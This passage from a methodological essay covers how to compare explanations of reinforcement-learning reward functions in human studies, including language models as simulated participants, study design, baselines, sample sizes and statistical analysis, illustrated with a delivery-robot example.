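The persuasion argument is a good one against ratings, but Xiong and colleagues apply it to all human evaluation, including tests in which people predict an agent's decisions. Persuasion doesn't raise scores on such a test, because the right answers come from the agent or the reward function. Someone persuaded by the false card about spills will still give wrong answers if the test includes a ramp that the robot would take. The complaints about skill and cost apply to objective tests too, and are good reasons to screen techniques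 first.

The most practical evidence in *XRL-Bench* also depends on people. Engineers at the game company NetEase wanted to know why a computer-controlled fighter repeated a basic attack instead of moving on to a special skill. TabularSHAP pointed to an input that marked the skill as unavailable, and the engineers traced this to a programming error. This shows that experts can use such an explanation, but not whether they would have found the error as quickly without it.

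### Language models as simulated participants

Wehner and colleagues' network can only process its 46 numbers, but a language model can read the same card as a participant, and a multimodal one can also process pictures. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 such models adapted versions of five published human studies and checked whether the models ranked the explanations as people had. The studies covered improving a medical prediction model, learning to judge blood alcohol levels, deciding when to rely on an AI, acting on advice after a rejected loan application and choosing films.

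The average rank correlation with the human results was 0.65, where 1 is the same order and −1 the reverse. By study, the average ranged from 0.51 for loans to 0.76 for films, and by model, from 0.31 to 0.88. Three of the studies compared only three conditions each, so a random order would match the human one a sixth of the time, or in 7 of 42 cases. The models matched it in 18. However, no model family was reliable in every study. Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet reproduced the human order exactly in two of these three studies but had a correlation of −0.5 in the third.

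Some disagreements may come from the human studies. In the blood alcohol study, people scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% with the three explanations. These differences are small enough that the explanations could rank differently if someone repeated the study. Kenny and colleagues treat the human ranking as fixed, so their margins of error don't include this uncertainty. None of the five studies involved a reward function.

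Kenny and colleagues also work out when a model's ranking can be trusted even though its scores are wrong. The model ranks two explanations in the right order if its errors on them differ by less than the gap between the human scores. Suppose people get 75% with merged features and 50% with clips. If a language model scores 15 points too high on the first and 20 too high on the second, it gets 90% and 70%, and still ranks merged features above clips.

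For reward explanations, the gap between the model's scores and people's may vary most in the comparisons that matter most. Suppose busy mailroom staff score 75% with merged features but only 60% with a full list of 20 weights, because the list is too much to take in. A language model can easily process 20 weights, so it might score 80% with merged features and 95% with the full list. The screen would then favour the explanation that works worse for people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) mentions a related problem from earlier research, "hyper-accuracy distortion", in which simulated participants answer more accurately than people would.

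Other studies are less encouraging. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that human and model answers differed notably when small changes in wording greatly changed a question's meaning, even with CENTAUR, a model trained specifically on answers from psychology experiments. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found that GPT-4o didn't accurately simulate the behaviour of 30 people. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025), language models correctly rated having no explanation below having one, but differed significantly from people on most measures. Such ratings may be good enough to screen out useless explanations, but not to choose among good ones.

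The model's answers also depend on the persona it is given, the phrasing of the prompt, the order of the options and the response format (*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, 2026). If reordering the options changes a ranking, that ranking is not worth acting on.

*UnexpectedParrots* suggests the more modest use of reading the models' reasoning for signs that a question is unclear. For example, a draft question might ask how many segments the delivery robot would travel to avoid a spill. If the ramp route takes 6 segments, one reader might answer 5, counting only the extra distance, and another might answer 11, counting the whole trip. Finding this ambiguity in a simulation is much cheaper than finding it in a study with 100 participants.

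### What a pass or a failure shows

If a capable proxy model gets the same information as people would and still fails the test, the technique probably doesn't provide the information needed to pass. Suppose a network learns from clips of the delivery robot on the level floor but can't predict rewards on the ramp. People might do better because they assume that spilling coffee is bad. But they would assume this even if the spill weight were +5, so they wouldn't have learned it from the clips.

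The proxy may also fail because of its own limitations, as the linear model's weak results show, or because it received a poor text version of a picture. A simple precaution is to give it an explanation that states the answer, such as the full list of weights. If it fails with that too, its failures with other explanations are weak evidence that those explanations are bad.

Passing the computer-model test shows only that a technique's explanations contain information about the reward function that some learner can extract. People may still be unable to extract it within a few minutes, from a few examples and without a list of features.

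### Checking a proxy against people

Before relying on a computer model as a proxy for people, researchers can check it against techniques that have already been tested with people. For example, a multimodal language model could answer the same 320 questions used in the Ms. Pacman study. A model that named the goal from nearly every reward forecast would be a poor stand-in for participants who did only slightly better than guessing. Unpublished results make a stricter test, because the model may have seen published ones during training.

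A proxy can match people's results on more pairs of techniques and still be worse for screening. In the invented results for the robot with 20 features, people did best with the full list, followed by the list with clips, merged features, bars, clips alone and no explanation. These six options form 15 pairs, or 13 without the two in which people's scores differed by 5 points or less. One proxy wrongly puts merged features first and matches people's order on 11 of the 13. Another wrongly puts clips alone below no explanation and matches on 12. The second is worse for screening because it would drop clips alone, which help people, while the first would drop nothing useful.

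Running the proxy more often doesn't fix such errors. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 simulated responses reproduced about 93% of a model's own pairwise rankings and 300 reproduced about 97%, but this measures the model's consistency with itself. Measuring its agreement with people requires human data, which Schröder and colleagues recommend collecting for every new application. Researchers can keep checking the proxy by including in the human study a technique that it rejected. If participants do well with that technique, the screen is too strict.

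## Designing and analysing a fair comparison

Techniques that pass a screen go on to a study with people. The main difficulty there is that an explanation does well when the test resembles it. A list of weights nearly answers a question about weights, and someone who has watched videos of the robot has had practice for a test in which she chooses between videos. Suppose a study of the delivery robot produced these invented results:

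| Explanation | Questions about weights | Choosing between clips |
|---|---|---|
| Three-line card | 90% | 60% |
| Two clips | 45% | 70% |

The card scores 45 percentage points higher than the clips on the first test and 10 points lower on the second. Averaging the two results doesn't show which explanation is better, because the average depends on how many questions of each kind the researcher wrote. It is better to test in both formats, report both results and add a test that resembles neither explanation, such as having participants read a description of a new building and say which way the robot will go.

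Test questions should also use situations that the explanation didn't show. If a clip shows the robot avoiding a ramp that saves 4 segments, a question about that ramp only tests memory, while a question about a ramp that saves 3 tests whether the viewer drew the right conclusion. But if the other clip shows the robot accepting a spill to save 8 segments, viewers can't work out from the two clips whether it would take a ramp that saves 6, though they could from the card. Questions about ramps that save between 4 and 8 segments are fair only if the robot's users will face such ramps, and the researcher should score them separately.

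The researcher should exclude explanations that contain the answer from the comparison, such as the full list of weights when the test asks people to pick the goal from a list, but can use them to estimate the highest score to expect. If only 90% of people who have read the goal then pick it, the other 10% were probably careless or confused by the question, and no other technique is likely to do much better.

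Whether participants can still see the explanation during the test also affects what the test measures. If they can, a question about the reward function's weights tests little more than their ability to copy. Keeping the explanation visible is realistic for an engineer, who would have it open while she works, but a colleague who meets the robot in a corridor has to remember what she read.

### Other sources of unfairness

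A study can unintentionally give groups different amounts of information. In Septon and colleagues' experiments, participants with reward decomposition bars saw them next to still images, while participants without bars watched short videos. The published difference therefore reflects both the bars and the change from video to stills, and the effect of the bars alone could be larger or smaller. A group that saw stills without bars would have separated these two effects.

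Time limits put long explanations at a disadvantage. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 17 of the 27 timeouts came from the quarter of participants who saw both saliency maps and bars. Unless the real users will be in a hurry, it is better to let participants read at their own pace and to record how long they take.

Researchers also tend to put more work into their own technique than into its rivals. A warning sign is a paper that describes several rounds of improvement for one technique and default settings for the rest. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this imbalance by making all their explanations by hand and refining them in pilot studies with 54 people. They then compared seven types of explanation, plus a group with none, among 286 people who answered reading questions with a virtual agent's help. Preparing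 all the explanations in the same way makes the comparison of formats fairer, but the results may not hold for algorithm-generated explanations.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, point out that a score always reflects both a technique and its packaging (the instructions, examples and charts that come with it). They plan to publish the packaging and to let each technique's developers submit their own. They also suggest testing a technique with both rich and minimal packaging to see how much the score changes.

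Participants can sometimes guess a reward function from common sense, without using the explanation. Most people assume that a delivery robot should avoid spilling coffee, so if a study uses only a careful robot, its results will credit the explanations with what participants already believed. When this happens, people without an explanation also do well. Towers and colleagues addressed this in their Ms. Pacman study by pairing every game situation with all four goals, so someone who always picked the most sensible goal would be right exactly 25% of the time.

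If an agent is badly trained, participants score lower for reasonably assuming that it pursues its reward well. Before the study, the researcher should compare the agent's total reward with that of the best possible run, and retrain the agent if the gap is large.

Results from one environment may not carry over to another. Septon and colleagues found that HIGHLIGHTS clips helped people in Pacman but not on a simulated highway. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, later tested their technique COViz only on the highway. COViz shows what the agent did alongside what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action. They considered one environment enough because earlier work had shown that similar techniques generalise. A second environment is most informative if it differs in something that could change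 the ranking, such as the number of features.

Online volunteers may also respond differently from the engineers they stand in for. Anderson and colleagues found that, among people who had no bars, those with a background in gaming or engineering described the agent better than the others. Background made little difference among people who had bars. A study of engineers alone might therefore have found a smaller benefit from the bars. Recruiting at least a small group of real users lets researchers check whether the techniques rank in the same order for them.

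### Baselines

Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group without an explanation in every study, to see whether people are close to guessing or lean towards certain answers. This group should get the same instructions, questions and pictures of the situation as everyone else. Suppose 60% of people without an explanation correctly predict the delivery robot's route from four choices, and 62% of people do so with an explanation. The explanation has added only two percentage points, even though 62% is far above the 25% expected from guessing.

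They also suggest a variant in which people read a plain description of the agent's next action, such as "The robot will turn left." This shows how much people can work out from the action alone, without the agent's reasons. If decomposition bars beat no explanation but don't beat this description, the bars may help only because they reveal which way the robot will go. The variant is unsuitable when the test asks for the next action. Towers and colleagues used it as the next-action text in their Ms. Pacman study.

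A baseline can also be an ordinary version of the technique under study. For example, Septon and colleagues compared HIGHLIGHTS with clips of frequent moments.

Baselines can be hard to beat. Rachum and colleagues cite ALMANACS, a 2023 benchmark in which a language model acted as the predictor and none of the explanation methods did better than providing no explanation.

### Saliency maps and reward bars as a worked example

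The experiment by Anderson and colleagues illustrates how easily readers can draw too much from a comparison. Its 124 participants formed four groups of about 31, with saliency maps, decomposition bars, both or neither. In scoring participants' final descriptions of the agent, the researchers gave 25 points for each of four basic ideas, such as the agent's preference for attacking enemies over friends, with small bonuses and deductions for details. They reported three tests on these scores:

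| Comparison | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 8.37 | 0.005 |
| Everyone with bars against everyone without | 6.45 | 0.012 |
| Everyone with maps against everyone without | 3.00 | 0.086 |

The published variances imply that people with both explanations scored about 23 points higher than people with neither. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the combination was needed for a statistically significant improvement over no explanation. Neither version of the paper appears to report a comparison between both explanations together and either one alone, so this result does not show that the combination is better than a single explanation.

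Suppose the effects of the two explanations add up, with maps adding 9 points and bars adding 14. These figures are consistent with the published tests. With groups of 31 and the spread of scores in this experiment, the group with both explanations would differ significantly from the group with neither in a little over 80% of such studies. The group with only bars would do so in about 44%, and the group with only maps in about 21%. It would therefore be quite common for only the combination to reach significance, even though each explanation helps on its own.

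To show that bars and maps together work better than either alone, a researcher has to compare the combined group with the bars group and with the maps group, and find a significant advantage in both comparisons. If adding maps to the bars raises scores by 9 points, a study needs about 180 people per group for an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power). With 31 people per group, the chance is about 20%.

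Whether the explanations strengthen each other is a separate question, which calls for a test of the interaction:

interaction = (both − bars) − (maps − neither)

In the example, the interaction is (23 − 14) − (9 − 0) = 0. The combination beats either explanation alone, but the maps add the same amount with or without the bars. Detecting an interaction takes twice as many people per group as detecting a difference of the same size between two groups, because the interaction combines four group averages.

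In two user studies by Amitai and colleagues, participants ranked an agent's preferences better when they saw COViz together with decomposition bars than when they saw only one of the two. Participants who saw both also received more information, so a further group with twice as many clips, or bars for twice as many situations, would help to show whether the benefit comes from combining two kinds of explanation or only from the extra information.

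The scoring in Anderson and colleagues' experiment may have favoured participants who saw the bars. One of the four basic ideas, each worth 25 points, was that the agent tries to maximise its score. The tutorial introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, and 36 of the 46 participants who mentioned this idea had seen them. This idea alone would account for about 10 of the roughly 14 points by which participants with bars outscored those without. The idea is correct and deserves credit, but scoring each idea separately would show how much participants had learned beyond what the bars showed directly.

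The researchers also assigned explanations to whole sessions of one to six people but analysed participants as if they were independent. If people in the same session resembled each other, for example because friends signed up together, the p-values are too small, though probably only slightly, since the 124 people were spread across 55 sessions.

### How many people to recruit

For right or wrong answers, the number of independent answers needed per technique is approximately

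n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected shares of correct answers, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5% significance, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. To detect a difference between 50% and 35% correct, n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.0225, or about 167.

Answers from the same person are not independent, since someone who gets one question right is more likely to get the next one right. With m answers per person and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For four answers and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6, so each group needs 267 answers, or 67 people.

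Each extra question per person reduces the required group size by less than the one before. Ten questions per person would reduce it to 47 people, but no number of questions could reduce it below 34. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 50% against 45%, would take many more people, about 625 per group with four questions each.

More comparisons also require more people. If six techniques are equally good and a researcher tests all 15 pairs at 5%, there is more than a one in three chance of at least one false finding. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests:

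| Comparisons | Significance level | Independent answers per technique | People per group | People in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two techniques with each other | 5% | 167 | 67 | 134 |
| Five techniques, each with no explanation | 1% | 248 | 100 | 600 |
| Six techniques, all 15 pairs | 0.33% | 303 | 122 | 732 |

Even large published comparisons are small by this standard. Silva and colleagues had 286 participants in eight groups, or about 36 per group, which gives 28 pairs of groups to compare. After a Bonferroni correction for all 28 comparisons, a study of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

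Some participants' data will also be unusable. In the user study for *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), which asked people to rate agents' behaviour, 30 of 40 recruits remained after attention checks. At that rate, a researcher who needs 122 people per group has to recruit 163 per group.

### The same people or different people

All these figures are for a between-group design, in which each participant sees one technique. In a within-person design, each participant sees several, and the analysis compares each person's results across techniques, which removes differences in general ability. If a person's answers correlate at 0.2, whether they are about the same technique or different ones, 34 people who answer four questions on each of two techniques can replace two groups of 67.

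The saving comes with a problem that is especially serious for reward explanations. A participant who has read the three-line card still knows the spill weight when she watches the clips. The researcher therefore needs a different robot for each technique and has to rotate which robot goes with which technique. Even then, participants may carry over habits, such as looking out for spills.

Counterbalancing, which means varying the order systematically, spreads such effects evenly. Four orders are enough for four conditions:

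| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Card | Bars | No explanation | Clips |
| 2 | Bars | Clips | Card | No explanation |
| 3 | Clips | No explanation | Bars | Card |
| 4 | No explanation | Card | Clips | Bars |

Every condition appears once in each position and directly follows every other condition once. This balances the average effect of practice and tiredness, but it doesn't stop people from carrying knowledge into later conditions. If reading the card teaches them the answers, they will also do well in the conditions that follow.

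*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) used a within-person design to study how people teach a robot by choosing between runs. The study varied whether the robot took its own uncertainty into account when selecting questions, and whether the participant first read an explanation naming the feature the robot was uncertain about. Every participant went through all four combinations. Someone who has read that the laptop is the uncertain feature can't forget it when she reaches a condition without an explanation, so the order of the conditions matters a great deal.

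A within-person design is most attractive when suitable participants are scarce, as engineers usually are. Separate groups are safer for comparing reward explanations among online volunteers.

### Analysing the answers

A mixed-effects model takes into account that some people are better than others and some questions easier than others. For right or wrong answers, its basic form is

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b + u + v

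where p is the chance of a correct answer, a is the level without an explanation, b is the effect of the technique, u is the person's ability and v is how easy the question is. A rise from 35% to 50% corresponds to a b of 0.62. If the researcher instead treated four correlated answers per person as independent, with the correlation of 0.2 used above, a test at 5% would find a difference between two equally good techniques about 12% of the time.

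The effect of a technique can also differ between questions. Anderson and colleagues found that the group given both explanations predicted worst at some decisions and best at others. They warn that pooling such situations can cancel out real effects. The model should therefore let b vary by question, which requires more than a handful of questions. Plotting the results for each question also helps.

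Confidence intervals show how much remains uncertain. With 67 people per group and four questions each, an advantage of 15 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 25. A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two techniques are equally good. To show that they are, a researcher has to choose the largest difference that would be unimportant, such as 5 points, and show that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero, which requires groups much larger than 67.

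Preregistration means publishing the main measure, the comparisons, the exclusion rules and the sample size before collecting data. It prevents researchers from choosing, perhaps unconsciously, the analysis that gives the best result. For example, Anderson and colleagues tested whether the bars were more mentally demanding only after seeing signs of it in a plot of their results. A p-value of 0.007 is less convincing for a comparison chosen this way than for one planned in advance, though the finding may well be true.

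Attention checks should be identical in every group and shouldn't depend on understanding the explanation. If a confusing explanation makes participants more likely to fail the check, excluding those who fail leaves only people who coped with the explanation, which makes it look better than it is. Silva and colleagues avoided this by requiring participants to pass a five-question quiz on the general instructions before the main task. If researchers exclude participants later, they should report how many they excluded from each group and whether the result changes when everyone is included.

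### Shared benchmarks

Gyevnar and Towers observed in 2025 that even studies with objective measures are hard to compare because the field has no standard benchmarks. Towers and colleagues have since published their agents, goals, explanation methods and anonymised answers, so another team could test a fifth technique on the same game situations and goals.

Rachum and colleagues proposed a more ambitious benchmark, EvalXRL, in August 2026. A language model that writes code receives a broken agent and one explanation technique, which it can use repeatedly while it looks for the fault. Some of the planned faults are in the reward. In one small grid world, for example, a large treasure earns 1.5 points when it should earn 10. After the repair, the benchmark scores the agent's performance P:

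score = (P after repair − P broken) / (P without the fault − P broken)

Suppose a sound delivery robot earns 20 per run and a broken one earns 8. If the repaired robot earns 17 when the language model has decomposition bars and 14 when it has no explanation, the scores are 9/12 = 0.75 and 6/12 = 0.50. Only the difference of 0.25 can be credited to the bars. As an upper reference point, a "cheat oracle" gives the language model a plain description of the fault, which shows how much of the difficulty lies in making the repair rather than finding the fault.

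The design tests every technique on the same faults with the same tools, which removes several of the usual sources of unfairness. It also allows for techniques that make a repair worse, and Rachum and colleagues expect at least one to do so by drawing attention to a symptom that is real but didn't cause the fault. However, a language model that can read the source code may find the wrong treasure value unaided, leaving little room for any explanation to help.

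The August paper contains a design and hypotheses but no results. Rachum and colleagues regard the benchmark as a filter until they have compared it with human judgement. They suggest doing this by interviewing about 12 people who know software engineering. As of October 2026, no shared benchmark appears to test reward explanations with people.

### A protocol for the delivery robot

Suppose the building's manager wants to know which explanation best helps staff predict the robot's route. The candidates are the three-line card, decomposition bars, two clips, and bars and clips together.

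1. *Prepare two robots.* One has a spill weight of −5 and the other −2. Check that both take the best route under their rewards. Half of each group learns about each robot, so common sense about coffee can't produce the right answer for both.
2. *Prepare the explanations.* Base the bars and clips on the same junctions. Test every explanation on the same number of pilot participants and allow the same number of revisions.
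3. *Write eight route questions.* Use buildings that don't appear in any explanation, and offer four routes in each. Check that the card, the bars and the clips each contain enough information to answer.
4. *Recruit five groups, one without an explanation.* Comparing all ten pairs with eight questions per person takes 85 people per group, again assuming 35% against 50% correct and a correlation of 0.2. If a quarter are unusable, this means recruiting 114 per group, or 570 in total. Use the pilot to check these assumptions.
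5. *Preregister the study.* The main measure is the share of route questions answered correctly. Secondary measures are a question about how many segments a spill is worth, confidence from 0% to 100%, mental demand and reading time.
6. *Run the test.* Assign people to groups individually and at random. Let them read at their own pace, then remove the explanation, because staff won't have it in the corridor.
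7. *Analyse the answers.* Fit the mixed-effects model and report results for each robot and each question, with confidence intervals.
8. *Repeat a shorter version with the building's staff.* A small group can't confirm the whole ranking, but it can reveal that an explanation fails with its intended users.

A good route question has a different right answer for each robot, and its wrong answers reveal what people misunderstood. In this example, all four routes deliver the same parcels:

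| Route | Segments | Spills | Points lost at −5 per spill | Points lost at −2 per spill | Points lost if spills don't count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One ramp | 6 | 1 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Two ramps | 5 | 2 | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| Quiet corridor | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The first robot takes the corridor and the second takes one ramp. Someone who thinks spills don't matter picks two ramps, and someone who thinks the robot avoids noise may pick the quiet corridor.

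### A checklist for published comparisons

- Do any of the test questions ask for something that one of the explanations displays?
- Did participants answer questions about situations they hadn't already seen?
- Did all groups have similar amounts of information, time and practice?
- Did the researchers tune every technique with the same care, including their rivals'?
- How well did people do without an explanation?
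- Could someone score well by choosing whatever seems most sensible?
- How close did the agents come to the best possible reward?
- How many people were left in each group, and how many did the researchers exclude from each?
- Did the researchers test the difference they claim? If A beat the baseline and B didn't, they still have to compare A with B.
- Did they allow for several answers from the same person and for the number of comparisons?
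- Did they choose the main measure and comparisons before seeing the data?
- Does the result come from more than one environment, and from people like the intended users?
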